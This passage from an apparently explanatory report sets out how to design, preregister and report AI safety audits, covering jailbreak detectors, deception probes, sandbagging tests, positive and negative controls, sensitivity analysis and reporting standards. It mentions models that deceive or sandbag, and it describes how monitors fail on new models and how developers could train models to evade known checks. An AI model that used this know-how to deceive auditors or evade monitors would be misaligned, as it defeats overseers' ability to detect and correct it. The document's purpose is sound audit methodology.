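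To show the effect, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The test covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked combinations that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or estimates that move away from the anchor. Some of this spread must reflect real differences between models and questions, since only the outlier rule is purely a choice of analysis.

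An auditor who picks a layer, a token position and a threshold has the same freedom. Some economists argue that registration adds little when anyone can repeat an experiment for a dollar in 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that rerunning published code reproduces only the version of the experiment the researchers reported, without showing the versions they abandoned. Outsiders usually can't even rerun the code from an audit of a closed model.

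### What to write down

The plan has to identify the model and the tool exactly. With Vaccaro's template, auditors record the checkpoint's hash (a code computed from the file that changes if the file does) and any reduction in numerical precision. For models accessed through an interface, they record the access date, because providers can change a model without renaming it. Guo and colleagues also fix the tokenizer, the chat template and the inference software in their protocol for *MECHAUDIT-40*.

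Auditors need to record their prompts word for word. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a language model check scientific programs for faults. When the instructions presented the whole research problem as the task, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs over eight readings. When they presented only the step that each program was meant to perform, it flagged 36.0%. The share of faulty programs it caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. The programs were identical, so an auditor who tried both sets of instructions and reported only one could have chosen between the two false-alarm rates.

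The auditor should list which calibration data the tool may learn from and which stays untouched until the end. The auditor should also list the controls and the result that counts as a pass. Controls can contain errors, too. Dong's registered plan for a study of reported results required reading every flag on an item built to be clean. The auditor in that study flagged 12 of 74 such items, and 8 of those flags identified real defects in how Dong had built the items. Without that rule, Dong would have counted all 12 as false alarms.

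A search budget limits how many settings, samples or repeats the auditor may try, and it can include a stopping rule. Dong needed faulty programs to test the auditor on, and planned to generate solutions until at least 100 were faulty or the model had gone through the problems three times. Generation stopped after two passes, with 110 faulty programs. The rule depended only on whether the programs failed their tests, so Dong could not have chosen to stop when the auditor's results looked good.

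The decision rule should state what result would support each conclusion. Dong tested whether repeated readings eventually stop finding new faults, and registered a limit of 1 percentage point for the gain from the eighth reading. The gain was 1.93 points, so Dong reported diminishing returns, not a plateau.

Finally, the auditor should define an inconclusive result. Li and colleagues audited five safety benchmarks on two models and sorted the ten combinations into four statuses instead of using a single "inconclusive" label. Three combinations did not suit the test, three relied on scoring methods nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check, and two passed the checks in place but remained exploratory. Each status calls for different follow-up work. None of the ten could receive a confirmed verdict, because Li and colleagues had not fully implemented all six of their checks.

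### Frozen values and frozen procedures

An auditor can fix the value of a setting in advance or fix the procedure that will produce the value on the new model:

| Setting | Frozen value | Frozen procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | layer 21 | try every layer on set examples and take the highest AUROC |
| Alarm threshold | a score of 9.5 | the score that 1% of set harmless texts exceed |
| Kernel width | 22.6 | the median distance between the model's activations |
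| Steering strength | a coefficient of 5 | the coefficient that shifts neutral text by a set amount |
| Weight noise | 0.0012 | a set sweep, with the best level retested on new questions |

Both leave the auditor no choice after the results come in. But an auditor who freezes a value assumes that the new model resembles the old one, and the cases in earlier sections show that this is often false. For example, the best noise level and the number of attention heads that a function vector needs both differ widely between models. Guo and colleagues found that the choice of model accounted for 47% of the variation in the depth where attacks disturbed activations most, which was more than the choice of attack accounted for.

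*MECHAUDIT-40* also includes the clearest test of what calibration is worth. Its detector has two parts. One is a classifier trained on known attacks, and the other measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those of harmless prompts. The detector raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. Guo and colleagues kept this design the same for all five models but fitted both parts separately on each. They also set each threshold by a rule:

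$$\tau = \max_k \; Q_{1-\alpha/2}(\text{scores on harmless texts of type } k).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the total false-alarm rate allowed, 1% in the main tests, and each part of the detector is allowed half of it. $Q_{1-\alpha/2}$ is the score that only a share $\alpha/2$ of the texts exceed. Taking the highest value across types of text limits false alarms on a small group of harmless prompts that tend to score high, such as encoded messages.

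With this calibration, the detector caught 78.1% of attacks from categories it had not been trained on, at a false-alarm rate of 0.66%. In a stricter test, Guo and colleagues withheld the model as well as the category and used a threshold set on other models. The AUROC was still 0.915, but the detector caught only 5.0% of attacks. The false-alarm rate was almost unchanged at 0.69%, so an auditor who checked only for false alarms would have missed the drop in detection.

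The fall from 78.1% to 5.0% shows the value of the whole calibration procedure, not just of a new threshold, because the classifier in the stricter test had no training data from the new model. Repeating the procedure on a new model therefore requires running known attacks against that model. Guo and colleagues report the two results separately because the strict test shows whether a detector works on a model nobody has prepared it for, while the calibrated test shows whether the procedure works when repeated.

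*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* gives a similar comparison for a linear probe on a trivia dataset. A probe trained on the model under test had an AUROC of 0.891, while one transferred from another model had 0.725. Choosing the source model by validation, without data from the model under test, raised the transferred probe's AUROC to at most 0.731, a much smaller gain than training a probe on the model under test.

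A procedure for choosing settings can still fail if it uses no measurements from the new model. The 60% rule for choosing a layer and the $\sqrt{\dim}$ rule for kernel width both adapt to a model's shape, but neither uses its activations.

Layer rules that do measure the new model need labelled examples, which should not come from the data under audit. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) describes one way to arrange this. To find a layer for detecting false answers on one question set, the researchers use $S$ other question sets. On each, they fit a difference-of-means probe at every layer $j$ with 70% of the questions, measure its AUROC on the remaining 30%, and choose

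$$L = \arg\max_j \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\text{AUROC}_{s,j}.$$

They then keep that layer for every later run on that model and question set.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also searches every layer of each of its 12 models and picks the one where the probe's probabilities best fit a calibration set. The researchers use the same set to adjust those probabilities, so, as they acknowledge, the fit at the chosen layer is not an independent measure of performance. They measure performance on a separate test set.

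Frozen values are still the right choice for testing whether a tool works without preparation, or when the auditor has no labelled examples from the new model. They are also easier to check than a procedure for choosing values, which has more steps. Any step the auditor leaves open, such as the token position or how to break a tie, can be decided after the audit begins.

### A sample entry

This is how an entry might look for a probe audit of a new 48-layer model. The audit and its numbers are invented.

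| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model deceive customers in 1,000 simulated sales replies? |
| Model | name, checkpoint hash, numerical precision, chat template |
| Tool | difference-of-means probe, code version, score averaged over the tokens of each reply |
| Calibration data | 800 replies on four topics, half of them lies about facts the model knows; 5,000 honest sales replies |
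| Layer | fit on three topics and test on the fourth, in turn; take the layer with the highest average AUROC; if tied, the earlier layer |
| Threshold | the score that 1% of the 5,000 honest replies exceed |
| Positive control | 50 lies from a copy of the model trained to conceal a fact; at least 40 flagged |
| Negative control | 500 other honest sales replies; no more than 10 flagged |
| Decision | 20 or more flags: two people read every flagged reply. Fewer than 20: report no sign of deception, with the rate the audit could have detected |
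| Search budget | one search of all 48 layers; if the positive control fails, one more with logistic regression and 50 new lies |
| Inconclusive | a control still fails, or more than 20 of the 1,000 replies are missing |
| Earlier trials | list of models and settings already tried; none on this model |

The positive control uses a model trained to lie because a probe that passes on prompted lies can still fail on lies a model was trained to tell. Flagging 40 of 50 would support a detection rate of at least about 68% for lies of this kind. Allowing a retry makes a poor probe more likely to pass. A probe that catches exactly 68% of these lies has about a 4% chance of passing on one try, and about a 9% chance of passing at least once in two tries if its detection rate is the same on the retry.

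Even if the model never lied, about 10 of the 1,000 replies would set off false alarms, so the decision rule starts at 20 flags. That threshold also limits what a clean report can show. If the probe catches 68% of lies, the audit has a 95% chance of reaching 20 flags only when at least about 27 of the 1,000 replies are lies. By calculating this beforehand, as SteerCheck's developers did with their power check, the auditor can check whether 1,000 replies are enough.

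### Margins, blinding and scoring

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), one of the largest registered studies of AI safety measurements, tests whether a model's scores change when developers wrap it in a scaffold. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, adds a critic or splits a task into parts. Six models answered four safety benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers.

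The plan set an equivalence margin in advance, treating differences of up to 2 percentage points either way as too small to matter. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that two conditions are alike, because the study may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test instead checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls inside the margin. Letting a model use simple tools lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.19, so the difference was statistically significant but negligible by the registered standard. Splitting tasks into parts lowered the score by 7.3 points, well outside the margin.

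An auditor who sets such a margin must also say whether it applies to overall results, single benchmarks or single models. Two of the three scaffolds met it overall, but only 4 of the 12 comparisons on single benchmarks did. On the sycophancy benchmark, splitting tasks changed the average score by 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

Gringras also blinded the judge model that graded refusals. Software first removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced each response, so that neither could bias the grades. The other benchmarks, which made up about 81% of the answers, needed no judge because software compared multiple-choice answers with a key.

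The scoring method mattered more than most of the scaffolds. If Gringras had detected refusals with keywords instead of the judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been created, reversed or overstated. Removing the answer options from otherwise identical sycophancy questions, and having a model judge the replies, raised the average score from 33.7% to 53.3% and changed which model ranked first. A plan that fixed the model, the questions and the statistical test but not the scoring method would still have allowed opposite conclusions.

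Gringras listed 29 analytic choices in advance and planned 1,000 to 2,000 alternative analyses, but ran fewer. The main check consisted of 18 analyses that varied three choices, and a broader exploratory check consisted of 384 that varied nine.

### Errors found after registration

Gringras and Li et al. both found mistakes after registering their plans. Gringras had registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, then realised they tested factual knowledge about AI. Gringras added a different set in a dated addendum and used the original questions as a control to test whether scaffolds disrupt a task with no safety content. A configuration error also limited all responses to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 with scaffolds.

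Gringras publishes these departures in a numbered log that compares the plan with what happened. Readers can check the log only because the plan was registered. Four entries record points where the study now follows the plan, including the use of the judge model for refusals.

Li and colleagues registered their plan on 19 April 2026 and amended it on 22 April. After registering, they found that their software listed one benchmark's correct answers first, so a model that merely preferred early options would score too high. One model had scored a perfect 1.000. They also found the fault that had reduced the measured effect of rewording to zero. They labelled every analysis they ran after these discoveries as exploratory. Together, their repairs changed the verdict for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

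They recommend that auditors publish a log of such errors. For each error, the log should give the misleading result as readers would have seen it, how the auditor found the error, whether it arose during an earlier repair, and how much the fix changed the result.

The protocol for *MECHAUDIT-40* is stricter. A correction gets a new version number and invalidates the final runs it affects, so the researchers must repeat them. If Guo and colleagues could not reproduce one of their 40 attacks, they could replace it only with an attack of the same category from a list fixed beforehand.

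A workable rule is to date each amendment to the plan and state which results the auditor had already seen. Changes made before the auditor has seen any results can stand as part of the plan. If a change comes later, the auditor can repeat the affected test on new data or report the existing result as exploratory. Reporting it as exploratory takes less effort but leaves the original question unanswered.

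### Audits as exploration

Much auditing is a search for behaviour that nobody has thought of, so no one can write a decision rule for it. Vaccaro recommends labelling such work as exploratory and confirming any discovery in a separate registered test. Researchers can also adapt a plan using rules set in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, they run a pilot, then add 500 tokens of context if the model gets fewer than 20% of the questions right, or switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it gets more than 90% right.

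Auditors don't need to register their settings in advance for every finding. If a model helps plan a poisoning, the transcript is evidence regardless of how many prompts the auditor tried first. The number of attempts matters when the auditor claims that the behaviour is common or absent. If an exploratory search finds nothing, its detection rate is unknown, and registering the settings afterwards cannot establish it.

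### Developers who know the plan

A developer who reads the audit plan can prepare the model for it. In one of Dong's studies, software that compared each reported number with its source flagged all 49 reports whose files disagreed with one another, but none of the 25 fabrications that were consistent across all the files. Dong notes that publishing this limit could help someone evade the check. A second auditor, a language model, flagged 23 of the 25, so using different kinds of checks catches some of what one check misses.

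The auditor can also publish a hash of the plan and keep the text private until the audit ends. Any later change to the plan would, in practice, change the hash. Li and colleagues did something similar when they printed the identifier of the version containing their plan but withheld the file for blind review.

Sealing works only with some precautions. A short plan with few options is easy to guess and check against the hash, so the auditor should add a long random string to the file before computing the hash. An auditor could also seal several plans and open only the one that fits the results. A registry run by someone else can prevent this by dating and counting every plan for an audit. The auditor can still publish the general method, including the type of probe and the rule for choosing its layer, and seal only the prompts and the control items.

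If the audit runs on the developer's own computers, secrecy ends when testing starts because the developer can see the prompts. The developer may also have trained the model against well-known tools long before the audit. Researchers who tuned the Booster defence against a weak test got a model that resisted only that test. Guo and colleagues tested only attackers who did not try to evade the detector, so their 78.1% result does not apply to a model or user that tries to evade it. Li and colleagues say their checklist has no provisions against gaming.

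### Registering a bad setting

Registering a setting does not ensure that it is sound. In Li and colleagues' original scoring of one bias benchmark, the software counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. If they had registered that scoring, Mistral-7B would have received 0.99, which looks like near-perfect fairness, even though the model almost always preferred the stereotype.

Auditors can guard against badly chosen settings by registering what the tool must demonstrate on the new model, along with how it will run. If the plan includes a positive control, a badly chosen layer leads to an inconclusive result instead of a clean report. Dong followed a rule of this kind. After a second set of programs failed a registered criterion on the third run, Dong abandoned the set and reported no results from it. A poorly chosen control gives less protection. For example, a registered control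 that used prompted sandbagging would not have revealed how poorly noise injection detects models trained to sandbag.

An auditor could also try many settings in private and register the one that gives the preferred answer. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template are asked to disclose earlier trials and confirm that they have not started collecting data, but the template includes the caveat that dishonest researchers can lie. Closed models allow a better check, because the developer knows when it gave the auditor access. If the plan was registered before then, the auditor cannot have tuned it on that model. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, readers still have to rely on the auditor's word.

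## Reporting how far a verdict depends on its settings

Even when an auditor fixes every setting in advance, the result comes from only one of several reasonable combinations of settings. A sensitivity analysis repeats the test with the other combinations to see whether the conclusion changes. A confidence interval doesn't show this, because it usually covers only the chance variation in which questions or replies were sampled.

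| Method | What the auditor reports | Suits | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting at a time | results as each setting moves and the others stay at their defaults | a first check of any tool | interactions between settings |
| Full grid | results for every combination | a detector with few settings | gaps between the values tried, and settings at which the tool doesn't work |
| Specification curve | results of all defensible analyses, in order of size | an estimate, such as a rate of deception | near-duplicate analyses that inflate one answer |
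| Worst case | the most harmful result and the number of trials | an adversarial test, such as harmful fine-tuning | how typical the result is |

### One setting at a time

Testing a tool with four settings and five values for each takes 17 runs if the auditor changes one setting at a time, and 625 runs for every combination. Changing one setting at a time misses interactions. Suppose a probe reads the last prompt token at layer 20 and has an AUROC of 0.55. Moving it to layer 30 gives 0.57, and reading the reply tokens at layer 20 gives 0.58, but making both changes gives 0.90. An auditor who tested each change only separately would conclude that the probe barely works and that its settings hardly matter.

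A result can also stay the same when one setting changes but jump when another does. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. One of their measures compares the model tested in a paper with a better model from the same family, released within 90 days of it. Most papers don't include test dates, so the researchers assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median difference stayed at 12.63 points on a capability index when they varied this delay from zero to a year.

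But about two thirds of these comparisons paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose release dates in the data were exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which puts the pair just outside the window and lowers the median to 8.54. Varying only the delay would have made the original figure look perfectly stable.

### Grids and specification curves

Running every combination in the grid shows how settings interact, but each new setting multiplies the number of runs. If the grid is too large, the auditor can run a random sample. A sample of 59 combinations has a 95% chance of including at least one from any given 5% of the grid, so if the verdict reverses in a region of that size, the sample would probably reveal it.

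Testing only widely spaced values can miss a narrow range where the tool works. An evaluation-awareness probe, for example, worked at layer 13 of Gemma 3-4B but failed at layers 12 and 14. A badly placed range can also make a useless tool look stable, because agreement between settings is evidence only if the tool can detect something at those settings. A sweep of only the three narrow kernel widths that failed on Llama-3.2-1B would show complete agreement, even though the tool gives almost no information at those widths.

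A specification curve extends the grid to decisions about data and scoring, such as which replies to exclude. The researcher lists every decision that has more than one defensible option, runs the combinations and plots the results from lowest to highest, marking which options produced each one. A multiverse analysis also runs these combinations but does not necessarily sort the results. Both methods suit estimates because readers can see how much a number changes and which decision changes it.

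*Frontier Lag* shows why an estimate's size and direction should be reported separately. The median paper tested a model 10.45 index points behind the best one available at the time. This gap ranged from 3.83 to 14.84 points depending on the assumed delay, but was always positive. Among the 746 papers with a usable test date, the median was 3.52, slightly below that range. Those papers may differ from the rest, but a sensitivity analysis can also produce a range that excludes the true value.

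Definitions can affect a result even more. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimated what share of papers in fields where they expected a human comparison had three faults at once: a model far behind the best available, poorly reported or weak test settings, and a weakness in interpretation. The share was 8.9% if the third fault required both a missing human comparison and a conclusion about AI in general, and 36.8% if either was enough.

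The share of analyses that give a particular answer is not a probability. Suppose an auditor runs ten analyses under each of two exclusion rules, and the tool flags the model in all ten under the first rule and none under the second. The share that flag the model is 50%. Splitting the second rule into three nearly identical versions, with ten analyses each, lowers it to 25%, although the auditor has learned nothing new about the model.

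### Worst cases and search budgets

The worst result in an adversarial test tends to get worse with more trials, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many trials were run.

Dodge and colleagues' *Show Your Work* (2019) deals with the same problem in machine learning research, where researchers often report only the best of many training runs. It recommends a curve of the best result to expect from each search budget. To estimate the curve from $N$ completed trials, put their results in order, $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(N)}$. The expected highest result from $n$ trials is

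$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, v_{(i)},$$

where the fraction is the share of all groups of $n$ trials in which $v_{(i)}$ is the highest result.

Suppose five fine-tuning attacks give harmfulness scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9:

| Number of trials | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.90 |

The curve is still rising at five trials, so a longer search would probably find something worse. If it had levelled off, the auditor would have some reason to think more trials of the same kind would add little.

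The original method can count the same trial more than once, which would give 0.79 for five trials instead of 0.90. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed that this estimator is biased and tends to be too low, and they derived the unbiased formula above. In a stress test, the original method's bias would make a model look safer than it is.

Both versions assume that the auditor draws settings at random. TamperBench's software used earlier results to choose the next settings, so its trials were not independent draws. For such a search, the auditor can plot the highest score so far after each trial, ideally for several repeats of the whole search.

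A curve also shows when budgets were unequal. Dodge and colleagues used theirs to estimate how much searching lay behind published results. In one case, the comparison methods had too small a budget. In another, they estimated that the researchers had left about 18 days of computing on a graphics card unreported.

### Search ranges that reverse a conclusion

Two evaluators with equal budgets can reach opposite conclusions if they search different ranges of settings. Suppose weak retraining gives harmfulness scores of 0.2 for model A and 0.4 for model B, while strong retraining gives 0.8 and 0.5. An evaluator who searches only weak settings will call A safer, while one who also searches strong ones and reports the worst case will call B safer.

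Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that searching one range of settings can make one learning algorithm appear better than another, while searching a different range can reverse the result. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, describes the usual choice of range as arbitrary and based on folklore.

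Cooper and colleagues treat the search for settings as part of the argument for a conclusion, and ask whether someone could have reached the opposite conclusion by searching differently. They developed a version of random search and proved that it prevents this kind of deception within a fixed limit on computing time. An auditor can apply the same idea without the formal proof by ranking two models only if the order holds across every range of settings that a reasonable evaluator might have searched.

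In an adversarial test, the auditor has good reason to prefer the wider range of settings, since a real adversary can use any of them. That reason doesn't apply to a detector, where a wider range may just add layers at which the detector doesn't work, so the auditor needs control results to interpret the sweep.

### Twenty settings and one verdict

In this invented example, an auditor uses a probe to look for deception in a 48-layer model. The auditor tries ten layers and two token positions, for a total of 20 settings. At each setting, the auditor first runs the probe on a positive control, which is 50 lies from a copy of the model trained to lie. The auditor then runs it on the model under audit. A setting passes the control if the probe catches at least 40 of the 50 lies.

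| Layer | Lies caught, last prompt token | Lies caught, reply tokens | Verdict on the audited model, reply tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | clear |
| 8 | 3 | 11 | clear |
| 12 | 2 | 27 | clear |
| 16 | 5 | 41 | flag |
| 20 | 9 | 46 | flag |
| 24 | 12 | 48 | clear |
| 28 | 8 | 47 | flag |
| 32 | 6 | 44 | flag |
| 36 | 4 | 42 | flag |
| 40 | 3 | 31 | clear |

With the last prompt token, the probe clears the audited model at every layer.

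The probe flags the model at five of the six settings that pass the control, or 83%. The share across all 20 settings is only 25%, which looks like weak evidence, but that figure includes 14 settings that fail the control. At those settings, the probe misses many or nearly all of the known lies, so a clear verdict there provides little information about the audited model.

The 83% is the share of settings at which the probe flagged the model, not the chance that the model is deceptive. The six settings use nearby layers and the same replies, so they are closer to one measurement than to six independent ones. The flags could also be false alarms, because a probe with too low a threshold would catch the planted lies but flag an honest model as well. The auditor therefore also needs to run the probe on an honest model at each setting, as a negative control. If the probe flagged the honest model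 at layers 32 and 36, those two settings would be unusable, and the audited model would be flagged at three of the remaining four.

The report should also include the clear verdict at layer 24. The probe caught the most lies there, but the difference between 48 and 46 out of 50 could easily be chance, so this layer shouldn't get more weight than layer 20. The next step would be to read the flagged replies and find out why the probe missed them at layer 24.

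### Choosing which settings count

Filtering by a control is sound only if the auditor chooses the filter before seeing the verdicts. In the example, other pass marks would have given very different shares:

| Lies the probe must catch | Settings that pass | Flags among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| no minimum | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 25 of 50 | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| 40 of 50 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 45 of 50 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
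| 48 of 50 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The audit plan should set the pass mark, because an auditor who picks it after seeing the results could choose one that gives the verdict they want and still sound reasonable. Someone who wanted to clear the model could defend the strictest mark as a demand for the best possible probe, while someone who wanted to accuse it could defend 40. If the auditor forgot to set a mark, they should publish the whole table and call the filtered share exploratory.

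Filters based on the audited model's own scores are even riskier, because an auditor who drops settings with noisy scores may really be dropping the settings that gave unwelcome verdicts.

The control also has to be large enough, since some useless settings in a long sweep will pass a small control by luck.

### A minimum report

A reader who wants to check a verdict's dependence on settings needs at least the following:

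- the default setting, the range tried and the reason for that range;
- the verdict at every setting;
- the results of the positive and negative controls at every setting;
- separate results for each model family;
- the search budget, including the number of runs and the computing time for each model;
- the settings tried and dropped, including those from pilots and crashed runs, with the reasons.

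Naming the default lets readers see which result the auditor would have reported without the sweep. Reporting each model's results separately matters because an average may not describe any of them. HiddenDetect, for example, did well on two models and not much better than guessing on two others, so an average over the four would mislead an auditor of any of them.

The verdicts and controls in the example above fit in a ten-row table. With thousands of combinations, the auditor can publish the full results as a data file and show the main patterns in the report. For a worst-case test, the report needs to include the setting that produced the worst result, the budget curve and the results of rerunning that setting with new random seeds.

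Disclosing all of an audit's settings and control items may help a developer train a model to evade the tool, or may help someone misuse the model. Tests for chemical and biological capabilities raise a similar problem. For these, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party, and including that party's statement in the report. Auditors could handle their most sensitive settings and their control items the same way.

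### How often researchers leave settings out

Papers that evaluate language models rarely report even the settings of the model itself. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of 4,766 papers and could establish which settings applied to the model in 3,052 of them. Only 36 of those 3,052 papers (1.18%) reported every applicable setting. Papers reported the prompting strategy most often, in 71.9% of cases, and the use of tools least often, in 5.6%. When the model had a reasoning mode, 21.2% of papers made clear whether it was on.

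Reporting has improved slowly. The share of papers that reported all their settings rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. It was 2.42% among papers on coding and zero among the 705 papers on education. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model extracted the data and full texts were available for only about a quarter of the papers.

These figures cover settings of the audited models, such as temperature and reasoning mode. They don't show how often auditors report a probe's layer or a kernel's width, or how the verdict changes with either. They also don't show that any particular conclusion is wrong, since an unreported setting may not have affected the result.

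### What standards and laws call for

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, comes closest to the minimum report. It gives full, half or no credit on each of 28 criteria, which cover the model version, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. One criterion covers results under alternative testing conditions. Another covers what evidence would overturn the report's conclusions, and whether the developer registered this in advance.

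STREAM also covers the settings of one kind of tool. If a language model grades the answers, the report should identify the model, describe any changes to it, give an example of its instructions and say whether anyone checked its grades against those of people or another automated grader. But the checklist has no item on repeating the grading under other settings, or on the layers and thresholds of a probe. It applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues designed it to grade how well an evaluation is reported, so a badly flawed evaluation can still get full marks.

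The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final configuration. It also recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting results from another. These recommendations cover the last item of the minimum report, but not a verdict at each setting. The document deals mainly with automated tests of capability and does not cover how to interpret results.

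The Network's advice builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to report settings. It covers benchmark tests rather than tools that read a model's activations or add noise to its weights.

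The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is also voluntary but has more legal weight. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show it in another way. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the underlying rules.

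The International Network describes Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter as requiring evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluator could hardly show reproducibility without recording the tool's settings, and a verdict has doubtful internal validity if it reverses when the tool is applied to the model's next layer. Both points are inferences from these general requirements, which do not explicitly oblige evaluators to publish a sensitivity analysis.

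The Code is more specific about elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises its provisions as a duty to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise underestimation and deception by the model. The examples include computing time, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. These affect how well the audited model performs, unlike a probe's layer, which affects what the auditor can detect. The institute's companion summary, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), includes activations and gradients in the access that outside evaluators should receive. With that access, they could run the sweeps and controls that a sensitivity report needs.

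The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require independent safety audits of the largest AI developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). From 2028, these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor's report must include "the methodology of the audit" and the nature of the information reviewed, but the audit provisions do not mention tool settings, controls or sensitivity analysis.

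The audit also concerns whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework, which is different from testing a model for deception or hidden abilities. An auditor could do this by examining documents and internal controls, without running a probe. The developer must publish the report but may redact it to protect trade secrets and security, so the public might not see details of the methods.

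The Act does, however, require auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. If the profession came to treat control results and sensitivity analysis as good practice, an auditor who used such tools in Illinois would have a legal reason to report them.
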